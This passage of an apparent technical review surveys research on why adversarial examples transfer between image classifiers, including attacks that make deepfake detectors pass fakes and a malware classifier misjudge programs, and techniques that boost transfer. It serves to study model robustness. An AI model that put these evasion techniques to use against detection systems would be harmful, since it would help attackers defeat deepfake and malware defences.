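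| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If the rule relabels every dog as a cat, a network that learns the visible shapes will label clean dogs as cats and score below chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something real about cats from the small alterations. The researchers acknowledge that, with random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the alterations.

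To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite a complementary result by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. Some adversarial examples evidently exploit something other than useful features, and those may be the ones that don't transfer.

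The three explanations are largely compatible. Gradient alignment is the condition for a small change to transfer, overlapping regions mean the condition holds in many directions, and shared features explain why it holds. The explanations differ on what makes a substitute poor. If the problem is the variance of the loss, a smoother substitute should always help. If the problem is that the two models rely on different features, smoothing will help only while the substitute keeps the features the target model uses.

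### Slightly robust substitutes

An experiment on adversarial training bears on this difference. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet-50 networks that had received this training at different $L_2$ budgets, and crafted targeted examples on each. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16. The targeted success rates were:

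| Target model | Ordinary substitute | Trained at budget 0.1 | Trained at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 (convolutional) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

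The training budgets are tiny compared with the size of an attack. On the same pixel scale of 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224-by-224 photograph by the full 16 levels gives an attack an $L_2$ size of about 24. Yet training at a budget of 0.1 quadrupled the success rate against ResNet-50 v2 and raised it more than eightfold against ViT.

Against convolutional networks, success peaked at a budget of about 0.1 and then fell. Smoothness alone doesn't explain this decline, since more adversarial training should make the loss smoother. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it doesn't change those features. The best amount of robustness also depends on the attack. The table gives results for an attack that raises the target class's logit directly. With cross-entropy loss, success against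 VGG-16 was 9.6%, 59.4% and 69.3%, so it was still rising at a budget of 1. More robust substitutes did better against adversarially trained target models.

A further experiment complicates the claim that ordinary networks learn the same fragile features. The researchers altered one photograph until the substitute's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a different photograph. They then measured how similarly another network responded to the two, using the cosine between its responses. With ResNet-50 v2 as the other network, the average similarity was 0.28 for an ordinary substitute, 0.50 for one trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.32 for one trained at 5. They conclude that transfer between ordinary networks relies on either a small overlap in features or a few very vulnerable features, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them.

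The similarities are comparable only for the same target model. CLIP's similarity was 0.53 even with the ordinary substitute, whose examples almost never fooled it. But within each target model, similarity broadly rises and falls with the attack success rate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible reason: fragile features respond to the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, a substitute can lose its most fragile features and still produce changes that affect fragile features in other networks.

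### Strong and weak architectures

Some ordinary networks are much better substitutes than others. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers. Examples crafted on VGG-16 and VGG-19, two older convolutional networks, transferred best under every attack, targeted or untargeted. Examples from most other networks transferred well only within the same family. Within the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, untargeted BIM examples transferred between networks of different depths close to 100% of the time, but with a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly five times the usual limit.

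Transfer was sometimes asymmetric. VGG-16's examples often fooled Inception v2, but Inception v2's examples were much less effective against VGG-16. Differences in accuracy on clean images can't explain this, because VGG-16 makes slightly more mistakes and so should be easier to fool. The angle between the two models' gradients at a given image can't explain it either, because it is the same in both directions. The cause must be something that changes when the models swap roles, such as the size of the target's gradient, the image's distance from the target's decision boundary, or the shape of the substitute's loss away from the clean image.

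Su and colleagues suggest that VGG's examples transfer because later networks build on its plain convolutional design. VGG-16 has a simple layout but 138 million parameters, more than any other network in the study except VGG-19, so the advice to choose a simple substitute can't mean choosing the smallest network. Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

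The best substitute does not always come from the target's own architecture family. Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet models and found that EfficientNet-B0 was a better substitute for attacking the large version of MixNet than the medium version of MixNet was. The small transformer PiT worked well as a substitute against every target model, while the convolutional network DPN-68b worked poorly against all of them.

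### Attacking several substitutes at once

An attacker who can't tell which substitute is best can craft one example against several. A common method averages their logits and attacks the average as if it came from a single network. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, Liu and colleagues proposed attacking several models together to make targeted examples transfer.

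The first-order formula shows why this can help. Suppose that each substitute's gradient has a cosine of $c$ with the target model's, that the gradients are equally long, and that their remaining parts are perpendicular to one another. Averaging $K$ of them keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest, so the cosine becomes

$$\cos\theta_K = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/K}}.$$

A cosine of 0.17 with one substitute rises to 0.29 when three are averaged and 0.62 with twenty. Averaging real substitutes helps less if they share peculiarities that the target model lacks, because averaging doesn't remove those. Networks from one family are therefore likely to help less than the same number of dissimilar ones.

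Maho and colleagues measured the gain by the size of change needed to fool the target model. Their score compares the average size $\bar d$ for a transfer attack with the averages for a white-box attack and a query-based attack:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{white-box}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the transfer attack is as good as the white-box attack, and 0 means that it is only as good as the query-based one. They excluded substitutes with an architecture similar to the target model's. For an attack that randomly transforms the image before each gradient step, the scores were:

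| Number of substitutes | Chosen at random | Chosen by predicted transfer | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.16 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

A single random substitute was worse on average than a query-based attack with 2,000 queries. Adding two more random substitutes improved the score by 0.59, about as much as choosing a single substitute well. The attacker predicts transfer by testing each example on their other models and comparing each model's labels with the target model's on 200 ordinary images. The test on the attacker's own models provided most of the benefit. It gave a score of 0.38 for a single substitute and required no queries for the selection. But all the scores assume that the attacker finds the smallest successful change along the chosen direction, which takes a few queries per image.

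Adding more substitutes did not always help. Against one small transformer, twenty random substitutes scored 0.47, but three well-chosen ones scored 0.56. A larger set can cancel out more of the individual models' peculiarities, so the lower score suggests that poor substitutes can dilute the useful part of the gradient.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Public models usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of architecture and training data. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, avoided this by training 60 detectors that covered every combination of three factors:

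- six backbones (the main body of the network), of which three were convolutional networks and three were transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
- five sets of manipulated faces, covering face swapping, face reenactment, fully synthetic faces, face editing, or all four together.

Each of the 60 detectors served as a substitute for the other 59, giving 3,540 ordered pairs of substitute and target. The researchers used each detector to alter 2,000 manipulated images, within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8, so that they would pass as authentic. They counted success only on images that the target model had classified as fake before the alteration. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted success are the same.

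They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several algorithms, and CW-EOT, which adapts the Carlini–Wagner loss to a fixed budget and averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. On the substitute itself, the attacks had average success rates of 99.8% and 99.96%, but the averages across all pairs were only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

To isolate each factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, while holding the other factors fixed. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both detectors. Sharing a factor raised the success rate by the following numbers of percentage points:

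| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same architecture family but different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but their order of importance differed between attacks. A shared backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT, so the best substitute depends on which attack is used.

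The effects of pretraining and training data fit the shared-features explanation. Pretraining affected transfer even though the researchers then trained every layer of each network to detect deepfakes, so some of the sensitivities it created must have survived. The researchers suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar decision boundaries and shared data gives them similar features, and that the two attacks exploit these to different degrees. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure gradients or features. CW-EOT also required the substitute to be wrong by a set margin, which may have helped its examples cross nearby boundaries.

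Unlike Su and colleagues, they found no significant asymmetry between groups. Transformers were not reliably better substitutes for attacking convolutional networks than convolutional networks were for attacking transformers, and neither kind of pretraining had a clear advantage. These results are averages over many detectors, so individual pairs could still be asymmetric.

The low average success rates could suggest that the detectors were fairly safe from transfer attacks. To test this, the researchers also ran an *oracle* evaluation, which counts an attack on an image as successful if an adversarial example crafted on any permitted substitute fools the target model. A stricter version excluded every substitute that shared the target's backbone or had been trained on all the manipulated images used to train the target.

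| Evaluation | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other detectors | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Oracle with all other detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Strict oracle | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The average describes an attacker who picks one substitute blindly and submits one example per image, while the oracle describes one who tries everything and needs only one success. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. If 59 substitutes each independently fooled a target model on 7.2% of images, at least one would succeed on about 99% of images. Even the strict oracle allows 30 or 40 substitutes, depending on the target model, and two attacks on each.

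An attacker can approach the oracle's rate only by submitting many versions of an image and seeing which one passes. This works against a service that accepts unlimited uploads and shows its verdict, but not against one that blocks an account after a few detected fakes. The researchers therefore call the oracle rates upper bounds. Even so, the oracle rate reached 64.5% without a matching backbone or full training data, so a detector can be seriously vulnerable even when the average attack success rate is low. Each detector came from a single training run, so the study can't separate the effects of the three factors from chance differences between runs.

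### One step against a random forest

A model with no gradients is a harder test for the first-order account. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a 200-tree random forest that classified Windows programs as malicious or harmless from 30 numerical features. The forest was right on 88.2% of clean test samples. They trained a small neural network on the forest's labels, which reached 74.0%, and used it to craft examples with FGSM and ten-step PGD.

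FGSM transferred better at all eight budgets they tried. The budgets are in standard deviations of each feature:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

These rates appear to be the forest's total error rates, since its accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.15 was 47.1%. They would then include the 11.8% of samples that the forest misclassified without any attack. This inflates both columns about equally, so the gap between them is unaffected. The paper's headline comparison, 52.9% against 45.2%, uses each method's best result, and these came at different budgets. At equal budgets the gap ranged from 3 to 9 percentage points.

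Alevcan and colleagues explain the gap by overfitting. PGD fits its perturbation to details of the substitute's loss that a forest doesn't share, while FGSM takes one rough step that works on both models. This fits earlier results on images, where Su and colleagues found that FGSM transferred better than BIM in untargeted attacks, and that BIM transferred better with fewer steps. But the momentum method of Dong and colleagues also takes many steps and transferred much better than FGSM, so repeated steps don't in themselves hurt transfer.

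FGSM's larger changes explain part of the gap. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, while PGD can move some by less, and PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller in $L_2$ distance. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's changes were about as large as FGSM's would be at 0.078. Interpolating between the results at the published budgets puts FGSM at about 40% at 0.078, compared with PGD's 36% at 0.10, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to about 4. At a budget of 0.20, the same adjustment makes almost no difference.

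FGSM may also suit decision trees because it changes every feature a little, and so is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. In a forest trained on digits, Demontis and colleagues found a tree in which the choice between eight and nine depended on whether one pixel exceeded 0.002. Raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 reversed the answer. When they attacked Android malware detectors and could change only a few features per program, forests were much harder to fool.

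The malware result comes from one substitute and one forest. The significance test ($p < 0.002$) treats the eight budgets as separate samples, but all eight use the same two models, so it doesn't show that the gap would recur with other models. The researchers also altered the numerical features directly rather than building working programs with those features. A real attacker has less freedom, because some changes would stop the malware from running.

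## Why does a targeted attack transfer less often than an untargeted one?

Targeted and untargeted success are the same for two-class systems such as the malware and deepfake detectors, but with more classes, an error can land on a label that the attacker did not want. For one set of altered inputs, the targeted success rate is the product of two factors:

$$\Pr[C_T(x')=t] = \Pr[C_T(x')\ne y]\times\Pr[C_T(x')=t \mid C_T(x')\ne y]$$

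The targeted success rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors in which the classifier outputs the target class. That share can't exceed 1, so the targeted rate can't exceed the error rate.

This rule holds only within a single set of inputs. If a researcher crafts one set for an untargeted attack and another for a targeted attack, the targeted set can come out ahead, because its algorithm may simply be stronger. Wang and colleagues ran many methods from the same ResNet-50 substitute at the same budget of 16. Four of them show how far the results can vary:

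| Target model | BIM, untargeted | MIM, untargeted | SU, targeted | Everywhere Attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 6.2% | 64.2% |
| Inception v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 2.8% | 44.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 28.1% | 4.3% | 54.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 23.0% |

On all seven undefended networks other than the substitute, the targeted Everywhere Attack produced its chosen label more often than the untargeted MIM produced any error, but it took 300 steps to MIM's 10. GRA, a stronger untargeted method, succeeded more often than Everywhere Attack on all seven. Comparing targeted and untargeted success therefore means little unless the algorithms are of similar strength.

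### Chance and a three-class example

Suppose a classifier has $K$ classes and its errors fall evenly over the $K-1$ wrong labels. The second factor is then $1/(K-1)$, which is 11% for ten classes and 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An attack that caused errors on 80% of ImageNet photographs would produce a given wrong label on only 0.08% of them. This arithmetic could explain most of the gap between targeted and untargeted success. But a targeted attack pushes the input towards one label, so it should do much better than chance if the push carries over to the target model.

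An invented example with three classes shows how the push can carry over and the attack still fail. The attacker aims for the third class and crafts a perturbation that reaches it on the substitute. The target model's scores change as follows:

| | True class | Second class | Third class (the attacker's target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Change | −1.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
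| After the attack | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The third class now scores well above the true class, but the second class is still 0.3 ahead of it. The target model therefore misclassifies the input, but not as the class the attacker wanted. A larger budget would not help. If the scores kept changing at the same rate, doubling the perturbation would give −1.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and the second class would lead the third by 0.4.

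An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the true class, but a targeted attack needs the target class to score higher than all the others, of which ImageNet has 999.

### Early results on ImageNet

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to study how often target labels transfer. They used five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph they picked a target class by hand, choosing one whose meaning was far from the true label. They set no fixed budget and instead reported the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. They crafted examples on one network at a time, then on the averaged output probabilities of four networks, and tested them on a network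 they had left out:

| Substitutes | Goal | Average size of change | Success on the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Untargeted | about 23 | 61–95% |
| One | Targeted | about 23 | 0–4% |
| Four | Untargeted | about 17 | 94–100% |
| Four | Targeted | about 30 | 11–46% |

With one substitute, untargeted attacks succeeded 80% of the time and targeted attacks 1.6%, averaged over all 20 pairs of networks. The targeted rate is still more than ten times what it would be if errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels. Random noise of about the same size never produced the target label.

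These changes were large by today's standards, since the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 16 caps the root mean square change at 16. The four-substitute rows also make the targeted goal look easier than it is, because the targeted examples were changed nearly twice as much as the untargeted ones. But the larger change doesn't explain the improvement over one substitute. When Liu and colleagues raised the change to about 31 with a single substitute, the attack still produced the target class on at most 5% of images.

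A competition in 2017 seemed to give a more favourable picture of targeted attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe how Google Brain collected 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences from competing teams. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished photographs, with $L_\infty$ budgets between 4 and 16, and the attackers could not query the defences. An attack's score was the share of all its attempts, across every image and defence, that reached its goal:

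| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Winning attack | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Best score against an attack's hardest defence | 0.34 | 0 |

The winning targeted attack's score of 0.40 is far above the single-substitute rates from about a year earlier, but much of it probably did not come from transfer. The winning team, which included Dong and Liao, reported seeing no targeted transfer in its tests, so it aimed the attack at several widely used public networks. Some defenders had built on the same networks. For example, the second-placed defence added random resizing and padding to a public Inception-ResNet that the winning attack also used. Every targeted entry scored zero against at least one defence.

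The team that placed third among the targeted attacks tested transfer between single networks on 1,000 images. Their ten-step targeted examples lowered the accuracy of other networks but almost never made those networks predict the target class.

Su and colleagues also found that targeted attacks transferred less often across their 306 pairs of ImageNet networks, even though they counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class was among the target model's top five predictions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, compared 23 attacks and tested only the untargeted goal, because most of the attacks could not achieve substantial targeted transfer.

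### Other classes in the way

One explanation for these results is that, as in the three-class example, the altered image leaves the region of the true class but ends up in that of a class other than the target. Liu and colleagues mapped such regions for a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the photograph along two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and recorded the label each network gave at every point of the resulting plane. The plane contained between 9 and 21 labels, depending on the network, so at least 97.9% of ImageNet's classes appeared nowhere on it.

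An attacker who takes a single step moves along one line, so most target classes may be out of reach however long the step is. This fits Su and colleagues' results with targeted FGSM, which hit a random target class less than 3% of the time even on the network that supplied the gradient, and did worse with larger budgets. Liu and colleagues also found that combining four networks did not help single-step targeted attacks. An attack with many steps can change direction between steps, and Liu and colleagues' 100-step version reached the target on its own substitute every time.

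If rival classes are what stops a many-step attack on the target model, the target class should often finish just behind them. Liu and colleagues' top-five results allow a test of this. With four substitutes, the rates on the network they left out were:

| Target model | Target class ranked first | Target class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% |
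| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% |

On the ResNets, the attack put the target class in the top five on nearly nine images out of ten, but another class often ranked higher. Rival classes account for most of these failures, though not for the failures with a single substitute, where the target class reached the top five on at most 11% of images. In those attacks, most of the push towards the target class didn't transfer to the other network.

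### Leaving together, arriving apart

A second explanation is that similar changes push an image out of its true class on different networks, but the networks then give it different wrong labels. In Liu and colleagues' maps, the border around the true class had nearly the same shape for all five networks, much as Tramèr and colleagues found boundaries close together on handwritten digits. Just outside that border, the three ResNets also gave the same wrong label, "orange", but farther out the labels differed, even among the ResNets.

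They drew a second map in the direction of a targeted example they had crafted on four networks. The target class's regions lined up well across those four. ResNet-101, which they had left out, had a target region with almost the same centre but a much smaller area. The regions therefore overlapped to some extent, but an attacker needed a more precise perturbation to reach the one for ResNet-101. Both maps come from one photograph.

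Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured this agreement on many images. They kept only the images that both models classify correctly when clean and that fool the substitute when altered, and sorted the results into three groups:

- The target model is *unfooled* if it still gives the correct label.
- It makes the *same mistake* if it gives the substitute's wrong label.
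- It makes a *different mistake* if it gives any other wrong label.

On three datasets with ten classes each, most of the target model's errors were the same mistakes the substitute made. The rate of same mistakes also closely tracked the overall error rate, with a correlation above 0.99. Networks similar enough to be fooled by the same example therefore usually chose the same wrong class, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the second explanation.

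One of their tests gives full counts. They crafted targeted PGD examples for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with random target classes, first on a ResNet-18 alone and then on a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together. The target model was a VGG-16:

| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 itself not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
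| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |

With ResNet-18 alone, 4,586 examples fooled the substitute. VGG-16 got only 15% of these wrong, but 63% of its errors matched ResNet-18's label, compared with the 11% expected if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels. Most failures to transfer were therefore images that VGG-16 still classified correctly. With the second substitute, VGG-16's error rate rose to 35% and the matching share to 80%. The number of errors with a different label fell from 250 to 216 because fewer examples fooled ResNet-18, but as a share of the examples that did, these errors rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

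Two networks always made some different mistakes, even when they were nearly identical. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights made different mistakes on about 20% of targeted single-step examples. Larger perturbations led the networks to make the same mistake more often but did not reduce the number of different mistakes.

Waseda and colleagues explain both kinds of mistake by extending the account that Ilyas and colleagues gave of fragile features. An altered image can contain fragile features of several wrong classes at once, and two networks can give those features different weights. A supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) proves for a two-class model that different weights are enough to stop transfer. In a simplified version, four features each count in favour of the true class.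 Network A gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and network B gives them weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so each starts with a score of 10. An attacker who uses A as the substitute reverses the two features that matter most to A:

$$A: \; 1+2-3-4=-4, \qquad B: \; 4+3-2-1=+4$$

A changes its answer and B does not, although both networks use all four features and are equally sure of the clean image.

To test the idea with more classes, the researchers altered images so that two networks would assign the same image to two different wrong classes, both chosen in advance. On CIFAR-10 this worked on 95% of images for a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, and on 92% for two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights. They then trained new networks on the images made for the first pair, labelled with one or the other of the two wrong classes. On clean photographs, three of the four new networks scored between 51% and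 71%, so the images contained real features of both classes. The fourth scored 10%, no better than guessing. Because the researchers deliberately put both sets of features into each image, the experiment shows that different mistakes can arise this way, but not how often they do in an ordinary attack.

### Fitting the substitute too closely

A third explanation is that the attack overfits to the substitute, exploiting details of its boundaries that other models don't share. From their 2016 experiments with Inception v3, Kurakin and colleagues suspected that the methods that fool the substitute best may transfer worst. Targeted attacks are more prone to overfitting because they usually need more steps. Wang and colleagues allowed 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. In their comparison, the targeted method SU reached the target on every image with ResNet-50, the substitute,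 but on only 6.2% with VGG-16. They attribute the difference to overfitting.

The results with several substitutes fit this explanation well, since an attack that has to work on several networks gives up some of what works on only one of them. When Waseda and colleagues added DenseNet-121 as a substitute, the number of examples that fooled ResNet-18 fell by a third, while the number that caused the same mistake on VGG-16 almost doubled. Liu and colleagues' examples crafted on four networks missed the target class on up to 37% of images even on those networks, yet transferred far better than examples that never missed on their single substitute.

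Overfitting also lowers the first factor, the chance of any error at all. Between the two copies of Inception v3, examples aimed at the least likely class transferred 13% of the time, compared with 56% for untargeted FGSM. A rival class can't explain this part of the gap, because being classified as a rival would have counted as a success.

Overfitting to the substitute is only part of the reason. Taking fewer steps reduces overfitting and sometimes helps untargeted attacks, but a targeted attack with very few steps fails to reach the target even on the substitute. Another common remedy, randomly changing the image during crafting, did not work in the competition either. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, found that small random distortions improved his untargeted attack but severely reduced his targeted success, even on networks he had full access to. The networks usually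 still misclassified the altered images, but not as the target. The time limit of five seconds per image may have contributed by restricting the number of steps. Later targeted methods use random changes successfully with hundreds of steps.

The choice of substitute also matters. The slightly robust networks that Springer and colleagues used were much better substitutes for targeted attacks, and they share more features with other models. An attack may therefore fit an ordinary network too closely because that network relies on features other models lack.

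The supplement on class-level transfer offers a related reason why targeted attacks transfer less often. An untargeted attack can aim for whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and that class is likely to be similar across networks, but a targeted attack has to reach one particular class even if the only small change that does so relies on features specific to the substitute. The researchers present this as a conjecture and say the difference between the two goals is still not fully understood.

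### How the target class and the number of classes change the gap

In the three-class example, the attack failed because the attacker had chosen the third class as the target. If the attacker had chosen the second class, the same perturbation would have counted as a success. The rule for choosing the target can therefore change the reported success rate without any change to the attack.

Liu and colleagues' results allow an estimate of the size of this effect on ImageNet. For untargeted examples crafted on VGG-16, where the attacker accepts whatever wrong label is easiest to reach, they counted how often another network gave the same wrong label as VGG-16. Combined with the error rates, this comes to between 15 and 19 of the 100 images, depending on the network. All of these would be targeted successes if the attacker had named VGG-16's wrong label in advance. When the researchers instead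 picked distant targets by hand, with changes of about the same size, the targeted success rate was 1% to 2%.

The three usual rules lie at different points between these extremes:

- The *most likely* wrong class is the runner-up on the clean image. It is often a close relative of the true class, such as another breed of dog, so a success can mean little more than an untargeted one.
- A *random* class is unrelated to the true class most of the time on ImageNet but occasionally happens to be a neighbour.
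- The *least likely* class is almost always unrelated. Su and colleagues checked this in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree by meaning, and found the least likely class more than five links from the true class for 96.6% of images.

With full access to the network, Su and colleagues' iterative attacks almost always reached the least likely class. A distant target therefore mainly increases the change needed to the input when the attacker can see the network, and mainly lowers the success rate when the attacker can't.

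The number of classes affects the gap as well. The table gives the share of the target model's errors that matched the substitute's wrong label:

| Test | Classes | Attack | Matching errors | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 to VGG-16 | 10 | Targeted PGD | 63% | 11% |
| Photographs of aircraft, ResNet-18 to VGG-16 | 100 | Targeted, three methods | 6–10% | 1% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 to four other networks | 1,000 | Untargeted | 17–23% | 0.1% |

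All three are well above chance, so wrong labels carry over to some degree. The aircraft classes are variants such as the Boeing 737-700, and they look so alike that a small difference between two networks can change the predicted class. Untargeted attacks on the same aircraft photographs often caused both networks to make the same mistake. When their predictions differed under an untargeted single-step attack, the two predicted aircraft tended to be from the same manufacturer, but under a targeted one they were more often from different manufacturers.

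Adding classes also tends to widen the gap, because it gives the true class more close neighbours, which makes some error easier to cause, and gives the target class more rivals, which makes that particular error harder to cause. In the data-free attacks by Yang and colleagues, targeted success fell from 62% of untargeted success on CIFAR-100 to 19% on Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes is probably not the only cause, since Tiny ImageNet has only twice as many as CIFAR-100.

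## Which changes to the attack raise transfer, and how far have they closed the gap?

Most methods for raising transfer are designed to keep the attack from fitting the substitute too closely. They transform the image before each step, change the loss, work on the substitute's internal layers, look for flat regions of the loss, or train a generator to produce the perturbation. Wang and colleagues cover more than a hundred of these methods, and their benchmark can be used to compare targeted and untargeted attacks.

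### Random transformations of the input

The simplest change is to show the substitute a slightly different image at every step. In the Diverse Inputs method (DI), the attacker randomly resizes the image and pads it with a border before computing the gradient. For a targeted attack, the step is

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k - \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(T_k(x_k),t))\},$$

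where $T_k$ is a new random transformation each time. The attacker submits the altered image without the transformation. A change that works only at one exact position and scale stops helping once the image shifts, so the attack settles on changes that work at many. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding DI to the momentum method raised untargeted success from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on ViT.

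Later methods use other transformations. The translation-invariant method (TI) blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over shifted copies of the image. The scale-invariant method (SI) averages gradients over darker copies, and Admix mixes a faint copy of another image into the input. Learn to Transform (L2T) learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step.

Not all of these methods help targeted attacks much. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while TI or momentum alone barely improved on the basic attack's poor results. They suggest that DI works better than TI because it draws new random values at each step. Momentum steadies the attack's direction but doesn't aim it more accurately at the target class.

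### More steps and a different loss

Earlier researchers had usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, as they did with untargeted ones. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran theirs for 300 steps, which took about three seconds per image, and combined DI, TI and momentum. They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that simply raises the target class's logit:

$$J_{\text{logit}}(x',t) = -Z(x')_t.$$

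They attacked 1,000 images released with the 2017 competition, using the target classes supplied with the images and a budget of 16. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the targeted success rates were:

| Target model | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
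| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the benefit from the choice of loss grew from 2 percentage points after 20 steps to 30 points after 300. However, the new loss didn't make up for a poor substitute. With Inception v3 as the substitute, its success rate was at most 5.3% on any of the other three networks.

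Stopping an attack early can also change which loss looks better. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared cross-entropy with Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed for targeted attacks, using several substitutes at once. Po+Trip succeeded more often after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%), but cross-entropy succeeded more often after 100 (87.7% against 84.4%).

The usual explanation for the weakness of cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds on the substitute. Write $p_i$ for the probability $F(x)_i$ and $Z_i$ for the logit of class $i$. The full gradient, which *S$^4$ST* (2024) gives in an equivalent form, is

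$$\nabla_x J(x,t) = (1-p_t)\Big[\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x Z_i \;-\; \nabla_x Z_t\Big].$$

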